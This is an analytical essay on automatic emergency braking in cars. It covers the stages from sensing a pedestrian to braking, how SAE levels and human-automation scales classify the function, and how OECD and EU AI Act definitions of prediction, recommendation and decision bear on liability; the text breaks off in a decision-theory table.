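# Levels of automation in driver assistance and liability for automatic braking

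## From detecting a pedestrian to applying the brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies a car's brakes without the driver. Pedestrian AEB responds to people on foot as well as to vehicles. Both are forms of driver assistance, a broad term for functions that help a human who remains responsible for driving. Both are usually paired with forward collision warning, which uses a sound and a visual signal to warn the driver that a collision ahead is imminent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) summarises a 2021 US statute as requiring new cars to alert the driver to an imminent collision and then brake if the driver fails to.

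AEB is already close to universal in new American cars, mostly without having been required by law. In 2016, twenty manufacturers pledged to fit it to at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, brokered the pledge together with NHTSA. On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that the manufacturers had fulfilled it. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) and 2026 for heavier vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Only five of the twenty sell vehicles in the heavier class in the United States, and Stellantis was the last of them to finish.

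The pledge covered new vehicles, so many older cars without AEB are still on the road. Its requirements were also fairly low, since a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. None of the basic standards that IIHS lists involves a pedestrian, although IIHS describes pedestrian detection as typical of today's systems and partly credits its own ratings test, introduced in 2019. A federal standard that requires pedestrian detection in daylight and darkness is due to become binding on manufacturers in 2029, but in late November 2026 NHTSA moved to delay that date to 2031.

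Many drivers now share control of the brakes with a computer. Sooner or later, one of these cars will hit someone, or brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. The law has several ways of deciding who pays. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a text message at the wheel. Strict liability does not depend on proving lack of care. Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. One appealing approach is to hold liable whoever decided to brake or not to brake, but testing this idea requires knowing where in the car that decision is made.

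### One pedestrian, six stages

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street lined with parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them, 30 metres ahead. The driver is glancing at a mirror. The car covers 13.9 metres every second, so it will reach the pedestrian in about 2.2 seconds. According to a brief description by AAA (2024), the American motoring association, a camera monitors the road, an onboard computer processes the data, and braking starts when the situation meets specific risk parameters.

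The first stage is sensing. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking*, these systems typically use cameras, and some combine cameras with radar. A camera records the shape and colour needed to tell a person from a postbox, but software has to infer distance from the picture. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly but gives only a coarse idea of what the object is. In this scene, both sensors have little to record until the pedestrian clears the parked cars, and no software can fix that.

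The next step is to classify and track the object. Software scores a region of the image on how strongly it resembles a pedestrian, as opposed to a cyclist or a shadow. A single image doesn't show the direction of travel, so the software also has to link detections from successive images and treat them as one moving object. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the car moves almost half a metre between images. Waiting for several images makes the estimate of the pedestrian's speed steadier, but each extra image leaves less distance for braking.

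The computer then predicts the paths of the pedestrian and the car. For simplicity, this example treats the pedestrian as a point, walking at 1.4 metres a second and starting one metre from the 1.8-metre-wide strip of road that the car will sweep. A pedestrian who keeps walking enters the strip after 0.7 seconds and leaves it after 2.0 seconds, 0.16 seconds before the bumper arrives. One who notices the car halfway across and freezes is still in the strip when the bumper arrives. The images from the first half second may be identical in the two cases. NHTSA lists four common pedestrian crashes: the car goes straight while somebody crosses, it turns right while somebody crosses, it turns left while somebody crosses, or it goes straight while somebody walks along the road. Paths are harder to predict when the car is turning, because it follows a curve that the driver may still be adjusting.

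Fourth, the computer estimates the risk of a collision. One input is time to collision, the number of seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 30 ÷ 13.9, or about 2.2 seconds. It is a poor guide on its own, because a signpost on the outside of a bend has a short time to collision until the driver steers round it. The system must therefore also estimate how likely the car and the person are to be in the same place at the same moment.

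The steps up to this point are estimation, which would count as prediction under the OECD's definition of an AI system, since that definition distinguishes predictions, recommendations and decisions. Choosing a response is a separate step, in which the computer compares the estimated risk with a threshold, the level above which the system warns or brakes. Engineers set this threshold in advance and must trade off two kinds of error. Lowering it causes more false activations, where the car brakes automatically although no collision was imminent (drivers call this phantom braking). Raising it causes more missed detections, where the system fails to warn or brake although a collision was imminent.

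Last comes the braking itself, which is a matter of hydraulics and tyres. On a good dry road a car can slow by roughly 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice that figure:

13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres

At 50 km/h the car covers those 12 metres in 0.87 seconds. If full braking begins when the time to collision is at least 0.87 seconds, the car stops short of the pedestrian. If it begins at 0.6 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. These figures don't include the time brakes take to build pressure, so a real system has to act somewhat earlier.

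A problem at any of these stages can keep the car from stopping in time. *Automatic Emergency Braking*, a paper by Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues from Canada's transport ministry and a testing company, reports that AEB could help mitigate an estimated 80% of rear-end crashes and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, assuming the system can stop the car under all circumstances. In practice, they write, it is limited by its sensors, control unit and actuators, as well as by the car's dynamics and conditions such as lighting and the state of the road. For rear-end crashes alone, AAA cites NHTSA studies in which AEB reduced the number by up to 49%. The two figures measure different things, and 49% is a maximum, but the gap between them is a reminder that a car may not stop in time on a wet night even if the system assesses the situation correctly.

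### What the car can do with the estimate

Designers can choose how the car responds to the computer's estimate, and the options differ in how much they leave to the driver.

The mildest response is silence. The system has detected the pedestrian, scored the risk below the threshold, and done nothing the driver could notice. This happens nearly all the time on every street with people on the pavement. Silence belongs on the list of responses because if the system stays silent before a crash, somebody will ask why.

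Forward collision warning comes next, alerting the driver to danger ahead with a sound and a symbol. Under the US standard, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), the symbol must be red, steadily lit and within 10 degrees to either side of the driver's forward line of sight. The driver still has to work out what the danger is and whether to brake or steer.

A prompt to brake goes a step further by indicating what the driver should do. One common form is a brake jolt, a short pulse of braking that the driver can feel even while looking at a mirror or a phone. Because the jolt is itself a brief application of the brakes, it suggests the right response. It barely slows the car, since a quarter of a second of braking at 3 metres per second squared reduces the speed by less than 3 km/h.

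Brake assist adds braking force only when the driver is already braking, but too weakly. Automatic emergency braking can apply the brakes even if the driver has not touched the pedal.

Many cars respond in stages as the risk rises, and the names on the equipment list do not always make clear which stages a given car includes. Volvo Cars' *Collision warning system*, from the owner's manual for the S60 saloon, describes a function called "Collision Warning with Auto Brake & Pedestrian Detection", which comes in two variants depending on how the buyer equipped the car. Both may detect a pedestrian with the same sort of equipment, but in the variant Volvo labels "Level 1", the driver gets visual and acoustic signals and must do the braking. "Level 2" gives the same signals, and the car brakes if the driver does not act "within a reasonable time".

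Volvo Cars designed the function to activate when the driver should already have started braking, and as late as possible, to avoid unnecessary intervention. The later it acts, the less likely it is that the pedestrian will still step back. In the street scene, that means acting near the 0.87-second mark, well after an attentive driver would have braked. The function may prevent a collision or only reduce its speed, and Volvo warns that owners who leave the braking to it risk a collision "sooner or later". Volvo is treating the system as a backstop, and its wording probably also reflects concern about liability.

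### The SAE levels

People often sort functions such as automatic emergency braking (AEB) by "level of automation", but at least two well-known scales use that term, and AEB gets nearly opposite grades on them.

The better known is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an international association of vehicle engineers. It grades features by their part in the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, but not choosing a destination. The levels are as follows.

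- Level 0: the driver performs the whole task, even if safety systems stand by to help.
- Level 1: a system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: a system handles both steering and speed, while the driver watches the road, responds to events and supervises.
- Level 3: an automated driving system performs the whole task under defined conditions, and a person must be ready to take over on request.
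- Level 4: the same, except that the system needs nobody to take over.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

SAE International assigns levels only to features that do some part of the driving on a "sustained" basis, as adaptive cruise control does when it holds a distance to the car in front for an hour. It excludes AEB because AEB provides only "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations" and does not alter the driver's role. It also excludes warnings, since they automate none of the driving. Roles depend on how the designers meant the feature to work, whatever the people in the car actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road under cruise control is still the driver.

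SAE International's publications differ on whether AEB is at Level 0 or outside the levels altogether. The scope of J3016 excludes it. However, *Active Safety Systems Terms and Definitions* (2023), a companion glossary, classes warning and momentary intervention systems as Level 0, and *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart for the general public, gives automatic emergency braking as an example of a Level 0 feature. These descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because Level 0 describes a state in which a human does all the driving, and a car with only AEB switched on is in that state before, during and after the emergency stop. Calling AEB "a Level 0 feature" is shorthand for this.

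The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) appeared on 20 September and rewrote the short descriptions of the levels in plainer language. It describes Level 1, which the 2021 edition named "Driver Assistance", as driver support for steering or speed, with continual supervision. The change is welcome because "driver assistance" ordinarily also covers warnings and emergency braking. The taxonomy still excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB).

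Mix-ups about the levels are still common, even among lawyers. *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles* (Wyatt, 2019), a generally careful article by a product liability litigator, gives crash-avoidance braking as an example of Level 1. This is wrong under the association's definitions and suggests that a car with AEB already does some of the driving. The definitions exclude AEB because the driver still does all of it. Volvo's labels add to the confusion, since an S60 with the "Level 2" collision warning is an SAE Level 0 car as far as that function goes.

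SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and the 2026 edition of J3016, which defines them, adds that the document is not a safety standard. A court deciding who is liable for an automatic emergency stop can establish from J3016 that the human was driving, but not who ought to pay.

### Grading the stages of a single action

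The other scale is older and comes from the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, and how an operator's performance depends on, among other things, the degree of automation. Their answer to the question of degree was a ladder of ten grades, which later researchers tidied up. In the form now usual it runs roughly like this:

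1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for that.
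10. It acts without any regard to the human.

The ladder's obvious weakness is that it grades only the choice of an action, although a machine may do a great deal of work before there is any choice to make. A forward collision warning relies on a camera and a lot of computing, yet it sits near the bottom. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by dividing the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and letting each of these four stages have its own degree of automation. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far.

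The street scene fits this model fairly well. Sensing is acquisition. Classifying, tracking, predicting the path and estimating the risk are all analysis. Choosing a response is selection, and pressing the brakes is carrying out. The table below places each response on both scales. It uses the ten-step ladder to grade selection and notes only who does the work in the other three stages. These placements apply the definitions to braking, and a reader could reasonably move the middle rows by a step.

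| Response | SAE level | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action (1–10) | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | Machine, alongside driver | Machine, alongside driver | 1 | Driver |
| Forward collision warning | 0 | Machine, alongside driver | Machine, alongside driver | 1 to 4 | Driver |
| Prompt to brake (jolt) | 0 | Machine, alongside driver | Machine, alongside driver | 4 | Driver, after a token slowing |
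| Brake assist | 0 | Machine and driver | Machine and driver | About 5 | Driver and machine together |
| Automatic emergency braking | 0 | Machine | Machine | 6 or 7 | Machine |

Every row has the same entry in the SAE column, as the SAE definition of "sustained" implies. A chime and a full emergency stop both last only seconds, and neither takes over the job of driving from the driver. By design, the scale does not distinguish between them.

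On the other scale, the rows first differ at the third stage, selecting an action. The machine acquires and analyses information in every row. From one row to the next, it takes a growing share in selecting the action and carrying it out. In the last row, the machine completes all four stages, and the driver may contribute nothing, perhaps because they are still looking in the mirror.

Selection is graded 6 or 7, and no higher, because the driver always finds out about the braking and in most cars can override it with a pedal or the steering wheel. The braking variant of the Volvo function first warns the driver and then waits a "reasonable time" for a response. This is close to grade 6, except that the wait is mainly a chance for the driver to brake first and only secondarily a chance to object. When a pedestrian appears so late that warning and braking coincide, there is no wait, and the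 stop is more like grade 7 because the driver finds out only when the car brakes. Either grade for selection, with the machine alone in the other columns, is a high degree of automation.

The two grades are compatible because they describe different things. J3016 covers who has the job of driving over a stretch of road, while the four-stage model covers who did what in one action. The four-stage model seems more relevant to a claim over a single stop, and I think anyone who wants liability to rest with whoever made the decision will probably use it. J3016 still matters because the job of driving carries duties, and the driver who has that job keeps them during the second and a half in which the computer is braking.

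### Brake assist

Brake assist is hard to place on either scale. If the driver in the street example looks up at once, they start braking one second after the pedestrian appears, with 16 metres left. But the driver presses timidly, as many people do, and the car slows at 4 metres per second squared, half of what the tyres allow. At that rate it needs 24 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If brake assist doubles the braking force immediately, the car stops in 12 metres, 4 metres short of the pedestrian.

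The driver decided to brake, but braking only as hard as the driver did would have ended in a collision. Brake assist determined how hard to brake, and that decision spared the pedestrian. The ten-step ladder doesn't fit this case well because it assumes a single choice that somebody makes and somebody approves. Brake assist scores 1 on whether to brake and about 7 on how hard, since it adds force without requesting consent. The "about 5" in the table is a compromise that treats pressing the pedal as approval of a full stop, which is a generous interpretation when the driver pressed it hesitantly.

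Engineers who work on remote manipulators distinguish between trading and sharing control, a distinction that describes emergency braking better than levels of automation do. A human and a computer trade control when one hands the task over to the other, and share it when both work on the task at the same time. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) trades control for a second or two, while brake assist shares it by adding force to the driver's own braking.

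Regulators do not always distinguish automatic braking from brake assist. NHTSA describes pedestrian AEB as a system that can "automatically apply or supplement the brakes", and supplementing the driver's braking is brake assist. Grouping them together is reasonable because the same sensors and computer may serve both purposes. But the statement "the AEB activated" does not establish whether the driver was braking at the time, so anyone reconstructing a crash would also need the pedal data.

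J3016 places brake assist outside its levels of automation because the intervention is momentary, so the standard provides little guidance on the function.

### Emergency braking while a Level 2 system is steering

The same car could also be on the same street with a Level 2 system steering and holding the speed. The driver's feet are off the pedals, which is allowed, but the driver must watch the road and supervise the system. The pedestrian steps out, the driver does nothing, and the car brakes hard.

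SAE International defines the level of automation by the feature that is engaged, so the car is at Level 2, and the emergency stop does not change that. Vehicles with driving automation at any level may also have crash-avoidance features, and at Level 2 these are separate from the system that is steering. The standard assigns the task of detecting and responding to objects and events to the driver, even though a crash-avoidance feature responded to the pedestrian in this case.

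The braking is harder to classify if the car slowed in two steps. A Level 2 system controls speed, and some versions may ease off for a pedestrian well before any emergency. That slowing is part of sustained speed control, so it belongs to Level 2. If the risk keeps rising and AEB takes over, the braking from that moment on falls outside the levels. The pedestrian could not tell when AEB took over, and very likely the driver could not either. SAE International acknowledges that a driving automation system may in practice share hardware and software with other vehicle systems, so even a list of the car's parts may not show which function braked. An investigator would have to check the car's records to find out which one sent the command.

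At Level 3, the automated driving system performs the whole driving task, including crash avoidance, so the same stop, with the same camera and brakes, would count as the system's own driving.

The four-stage model describes the Level 2 stop in the same way as any other emergency stop, with the machine acquiring and analysing the information, selecting the action and carrying it out. This is accurate about the braking but leaves out how the driver's task has changed. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves insisted that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In the manually driven car, the driver's foot was near the brake and a warning had a fair chance of producing a stop. Under Level 2, the driver first has to notice, then work out what the car is already doing, then find the pedal. At grade 6 on the ladder, the human has a limited time to step in. With a time to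 collision of 2.2 seconds at the outset and a car that brakes as late as it can, a supervising driver may formally have that time but be unable to use it.

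## Prediction, recommendation and decision

Any argument about who decided to brake needs a definition of a decision. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, 2024) lists predictions, recommendations and decisions among the outputs of AI systems, and notes that a driver-assist system can produce all three. It may "predict" that part of a camera image is a pedestrian, "recommend" braking, or "decide" to brake.

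The OECD ranks decisions as the most autonomous of these outputs and predictions as the least. This order makes sense in a car because each step up leaves less for people to do. After a prediction, someone still has to judge whether a pedestrian is in danger, choose what to do and press the pedal. After a recommendation, the driver only has to accept it and brake, and after a decision the driver doesn't have to do anything.

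The memorandum uses "prediction" more broadly than ordinary English does, to include estimates about the present, such as whether the object in an image is a person. An AEB system also forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Mistakes in the two kinds of estimate leave different evidence. Anyone with the stored image can check whether the object was a person or a postbox. Nobody can fully check a forecast of a collision once the car has braked, because the braking may have prevented the collision. If a driver complains of a false activation, the manufacturer may reply that the pedestrian was about to step out, and neither can prove whether that is true.

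The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system. It wrote the definition to establish which systems are covered by its recommendation on AI, a set of principles for governments. A supplier therefore can't cite the OECD to argue that it isn't responsible because its system's output is a prediction. The definition's terms are still useful for describing what a car did.

### The European Commission's account of the same outputs

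The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system in very similar words and lists the same kinds of output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that definition element by element. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

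A recommendation can be a potential decision that a human will evaluate, such as a candidate to hire, but if recommendations "are automatically applied, they become decisions". In a car, a prompt to brake is a recommendation as long as the driver has to press the pedal. If engineers connect the same output to the brakes, it becomes a decision, even if the software that produces it isn't rewritten.

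The Commission states that, of the types of output, predictions "require the least human involvement". This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's ranking, in which predictions are the least autonomous output and so leave the most for people to do. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of decisions as a fully automated process that produces an outcome "without any human intervention", since no output can involve people less than that.

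One way to reconcile the two documents is to separate producing an output from acting on it. No human helps the car score an image region as a pedestrian or compute a brake command, so predictions and decisions need equally little human involvement to produce. The OECD's order appears only when one counts the human work that comes afterwards. Neither count gives predictions alone the least human involvement. The Commission cites the OECD memorandum elsewhere in its guidelines, so its drafters knew the document and may simply have reversed its ranking when they condensed it.

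The OECD's ranking is the better guide for braking. It grades an output by how much a person must still do before the output has an effect on the road, and that amount depends on more than the software.

### How far the AI Act applies to cars

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply to cars, so these definitions matter less to carmakers than they otherwise would. The Act sorts EU product laws into two lists. *Annex I*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of those lists, shows the two main laws on approving cars for sale, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, in Section B. For high-risk AI systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) excludes nearly everything in the Act except the rule that classifies them as high-risk and a group of closing provisions, several of which amend other laws.

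The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 2(2) in July 2026 but kept this arrangement. The main change between the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* is that a new article on real-world testing and a few more of the surrounding provisions now apply to Section B products. In the recitals to the amendment, EU legislators state that such systems are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Private drivers also have no duties under the Act, because it exempts people who use an AI system in a purely personal activity.

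The Act's requirements for high-risk systems can still affect cars indirectly. When the Commission writes certain detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components, it has to take those requirements "into account". Mishcon's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces this clause for the general law on vehicle approval, and the European Commission's *Article 109* has the matching clause for Regulation 2019/2144. The clause in Regulation 2019/2144 is attached to an article on automated vehicles, so the general approval law seems the likelier route for AEB. Both clauses have applied since 27 July 2026, but the high-risk classification of AI in products starts on 2 August 2028. A duty to take requirements into account is much weaker than a duty to meet them, and carmakers will not know what it means in practice until the Commission writes the rules.

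The Act's classification of systems is still instructive because it does not depend on the type of output. An AI system counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A safety component is high-risk if the product must undergo third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) lists the "monitoring and detection of situations which may lead to physical harm" among safety functions. It counts false negatives, late outputs and misclassifications as possible failures, and gives preventing a protective response as an example of endangerment. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft's examples of safety components include AI that provides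 lane assistance in vehicles.

The draft predates the July amendment, which clarified what a safety function is but kept both grounds for qualifying as a safety component. A pedestrian detector would probably qualify on either ground, even if it only made predictions.

The definition of an AI system excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A detector that learned from labelled images clearly meets the definition. A line of code that applies the brakes when the estimated risk exceeds a fixed number would probably fall outside it if somebody assessed that line alone, even though it is the part of the car that most obviously chooses an action. Nobody is likely to assess it alone, since the Commission tells readers to look at the architecture and function of the whole system, but the example shows that the word "AI" does little to identify which part makes the decision.

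### The argument that perception software only predicts

A company that makes software for recognising pedestrians might object to the idea that its product decides anything. The argument has four premises:

1. The perception software outputs estimates, such as "pedestrian, 93% confidence, 30 metres ahead".
2. An estimate is not a choice of action. Whether to brake also depends on the car's speed and on the harm that needless braking could do.
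3. The driver or some other part of the car turns the estimate into a response.
4. Whoever or whatever turns the estimate into a response makes the decision.

Therefore the perception software decides nothing.

*Intention-Aware Decision-Making for Mixed Intersection Scenarios* (Varga, Yang and Hohmann, 2023) describes software that separates prediction from decision when an automated vehicle meets a pedestrian at a crossing without traffic lights. A neural network estimates the pedestrian's intention to cross as a number between 0 and 1. A separate set of simple rules compares that number, along with the pedestrian's position and speed, with fixed limits to determine whether the vehicle stops or goes. The separation was meant to let people trace and verify the decision even though they couldn't easily trace the estimate.

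The rules in this design do not rely on the intention estimate alone. In one simulated test, a pedestrian approached quickly and then stopped short of the street. The intention value was only 0.2, but the vehicle slowed because of the pedestrian's speed and accelerated again after the pedestrian stopped. The maker of the intention estimator could fairly argue that someone else decided the vehicle should slow.

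The argument is weaker where it assumes that deciding consists only of turning an estimate into a response. In a typical AEB system, that step compares the estimate with a threshold that engineers set in advance. At a given speed and distance, the estimate therefore determines whether the car brakes. Similarly, a tennis line judge only reports where the ball landed, and the rules determine who gets the point, but a player who loses a match on a bad call will still think the judge decided it.

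The word "decide" covers both setting a policy and settling a case under it. Engineers set the policy when they choose the threshold, and the outcome of each case then depends largely on the software's estimate. Someone who says the software "only predicts" is right that it didn't set the policy, but it may still have had a part in settling the case.

### The same detector wired to a chime and then to the brakes

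Suppose a manufacturer sells a car whose pedestrian detector can only sound a chime. The following year it connects the same detector, with the same software, to the brakes. Given the same street scene, the detector produces the same score for a pedestrian in both cars, but the driver of the older car hears a chime and has to brake, while the newer car stops by itself.

The car's output has gone from a warning to a decision without any change in the detector. This supports part of the "only predicts" argument, because the detector alone can't determine whether an output counts as a decision. The detector's supplier may not know which of the two cars will use it. The example is realistic, since one variant of Volvo's collision warning leaves the braking to the driver and the other can brake.

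Whether a detector is wired to a warning chime or to the brakes matters to whoever builds it. A false alarm from the chime annoys the driver, while false braking may cause a rear-end collision. A detector that mistakes one shadow in ten thousand for a person might therefore be good enough for the chime but not for the brakes. Its estimate is the same in both cars, but has to meet a higher standard in the car with automatic braking. A supplier who knows the detector will trigger the brakes can't reasonably test it only to the standard for a chime.

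The chime is also hard to classify because it might mean "there is a danger ahead", which is a prediction, or "brake now", which is a recommendation. The manufacturer can settle this without changing the sound or the code, by writing in the owner's manual that the chime "informs the driver of a hazard" or "prompts the driver to brake".

### Objects that the detector discards

Detectors produce many low-confidence detections, most of them shadows, poles and reflections, and engineers commonly set the software to discard those below a minimum confidence. Suppose the minimum is 30% and a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van scores 25%. The detector then reports nothing, so the part of the system that estimates risk can't weigh a 25% chance of a person at the kerb against the harm of a collision.

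A detector that deletes each faint candidate separately can lose a lot of evidence, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose that in any one image a half-hidden pedestrian produces a faint candidate 60% of the time, and an empty piece of kerb does so 10% of the time. One faint candidate then multiplies the odds that a person is there by six. If the images are independent, three in a row multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which raises starting odds of 1 to 100 to about 2 to 1, or a probability of 68%. The true gain is smaller because the images are not independent, since the same shadow tends to produce a false candidate each time. But at 30 images a second, the evidence would arrive within a tenth of a second.

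This detector does more than estimate. Somebody chose the 30% threshold, trading missed pedestrians against false alarms. The software deletes every object that scores below it, so no later stage can brake for that object based on that image. The maker could correctly reply that the detector selects what deserves attention and not an action, but the difference is slight when the car can respond only to what is on the list. Premise 2, that an estimate is not a choice of action, holds for the scores the detector passes on but fails for the candidates it deletes.

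Deleting candidates is often sensible, because a car that tracked every reflection might brake for many of them. A designer could instead pass on the faint candidates with their low scores and apply a limit in the braking software. The detector would then come much closer to only predicting, but the system would need more computing and probably produce more false tracks.

### Silence

When a car gives no warning on a street with many pedestrians, its driver may assume that nobody is about to step out. This is partly justified. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will step out, and that in daylight the system warns in 90% of such cases and gives no false warnings. Silence then lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000. If the system warns in only half of such cases at night, silence lowers it to about 1 in 200. The driver can't tell this difference from the silence alone, so one who learned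 to trust it in daylight will trust it too much after dark.

Even with a perfect detector, the system may be silent because it is not yet due to act. Volvo designed its function to act as late as possible, and in the street scene more than a second can pass between the pedestrian's appearance and the last moment at which full braking would still stop the car in time. The software may be tracking the pedestrian throughout. The system can also be silent because the score was below the threshold, the detector deleted the object, or dirt covers the camera and the car has failed to report it.

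The Commission describes a decision as requiring an outcome in the system's surroundings, so a system that does nothing has hardly made one. Yet the software may have compared the risk with the threshold dozens of times and got "no" each time. Each "no" was as automatic as a "yes" would have been, and the car carried it out by not applying the brakes. It seems artificial to count the comparison as a decision only when it ends in braking.

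The case is different if the detector removed the pedestrian from its output. The braking software then made no comparison for that person, and only the detector ruled out a response. If the argument that the detector "only predicts" were sound, nothing in the car would have decided anything about that pedestrian. The European Commission's draft on high-risk systems avoids this difficulty by also counting it as endangerment when an AI system causes a product to "remain in an unsafe state".

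### A single network from image to brake

Engineers can also train one neural network to convert camera images into a braking force without first listing the objects in them. This design is better known from automated driving than from emergency braking, but regulators have begun to consider it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a United Nations working group on AI in vehicles has drafted a reference document that covers "end-to-end systems" as well as perception, planning and motion control, and lists black-box behaviour as a risk.

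The "only predicts" argument doesn't apply to this network, because the network doesn't output a statement that a pedestrian is present. Some part of it probably responds to pedestrians, and engineers may add a second output that draws boxes around people on a screen. But the braking need not depend on those boxes, so a correct box doesn't show that the car "saw" the pedestrian and "chose" not to brake.

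The maker might still argue that this network, too, only predicts. One way to train such a network is to record careful drivers and adjust the network until its output matches how hard they pressed the brake. Its output is then an estimate of what a careful driver would do, which fits the Commission's definition of a prediction, "an estimate about an unknown value".

The estimate directly controls the brakes, so the same number is a prediction when an engineer compares it with recorded drivers and a decision when the car acts on it. The European Commission similarly acknowledges that text and images can technically be seen as a sequence of "predictions" or "decisions". If a complete braking system can count as a predictor, then proving that a component predicts does not prove that it doesn't decide.

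Separate modules still have a practical advantage over a single network, which may not produce a score for each detected object. After a crash, an investigator with suitable records can find out whether the detector gave the pedestrian a low score or the braking software failed to act on a high one.

### Software, wiring and label

The distinction between prediction and decision lies partly in the software itself. An expert could determine from the code and the data passed between modules whether the program separately estimates that a pedestrian is present, and whether it deletes faint candidates or passes them on. This would not require knowing the manufacturer's terminology.

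Whether a system's output is a recommendation or a decision depends mostly on how it is connected to the brakes. If the output reaches the brakes without a person acting on it, it is a decision. The connection may be a cable, but in a modern car it is as likely to be a setting that a software update can change. An investigator therefore needs to know how the car was configured on the day of the crash.

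Calling a chime "information" or "advice" doesn't change what the car does, and neither does calling a braking force a prediction of what a good driver would do. A subtler example is the pedestrian's "intention value" in the crossing design by Varga and colleagues. To keep the vehicle from waiting forever for somebody who doesn't want to cross, the rules lower this value by multiplying it by 0.9 raised to a power that grows with time. If the power equals the number of seconds, a value of 0.8 falls to 0.5 in about four and a half seconds, even if the pedestrian still wants to cross just as much. Varga and colleagues still call the lowered number the pedestrian's intention, but it now partly measures how long the designers want the vehicle to wait, which is a policy.

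Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on how its provider describes it in instructions and sales material, so the provider has some control over whether the system is legally treated as having a safety function. The July 2026 amendment limits that control. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety always is.

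A supplier of perception software can therefore defend a narrower claim than "it only predicts", namely that its detector passed on a score reflecting its actual confidence in every candidate and had no connection to the brakes, if the code and wiring confirm this. Whether that would protect the supplier from liability depends on product liability law.

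## When a probability becomes a braking command

Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing the threshold at which a car should brake by itself. Let p be the probability that the car will hit the pedestrian unless it brakes by itself. Braking is a mistake if no collision was coming, which has probability 1 − p. That mistake costs C_false, which covers the fright, the spilled coffee and, occasionally, a collision with the car behind. Not braking is a mistake with probability p, and it costs C_miss, the harm that braking would have prevented. On average, braking costs (1 − p) × C_false and not braking costs p × C_miss, so the car should brake when

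p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed detection is 200 times as harmful as a false activation, the threshold for braking is a collision probability of 1/201, or about 0.5%. A car that follows this rule will brake hard even when it is 99% likely to pass the pedestrian safely.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed activation to the harm from a false one. At 20 to 1 the threshold is nearly 5%, and at 2,000 to 1 it is 0.05%. The ratio varies even for one car, because a false activation does almost no harm on an empty road but may kill somebody when a lorry is close behind. Late braking also raises the threshold. If the car can prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles from about 0.5% to about 1%.

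### Why most automatic braking can be unwarranted

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100,000 between a car and a pedestrian is truly dangerous. The system brakes in 95% of the dangerous encounters and in 1 of every 10,000 harmless ones. In ten million encounters, the car then brakes in 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and in about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Only about 9% of these brakings are warranted.

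Even with an error rate of only 1 in 10,000, false activations outnumber warranted ones because harmless encounters are so common. A driver who has 100 encounters a day would experience a false activation about every 100 days and a warranted one about every three years.

The system is still well worth having if a missed detection is 200 times as bad as a false activation. The table uses this ratio, with each false activation counted as 1. The middle setting is the one just described, and all three are hypothetical.

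| Setting | Dangerous encounters caught (of 100) | False activations | Share of brakings warranted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic braking | 0 | 0 | – | 20,000 |
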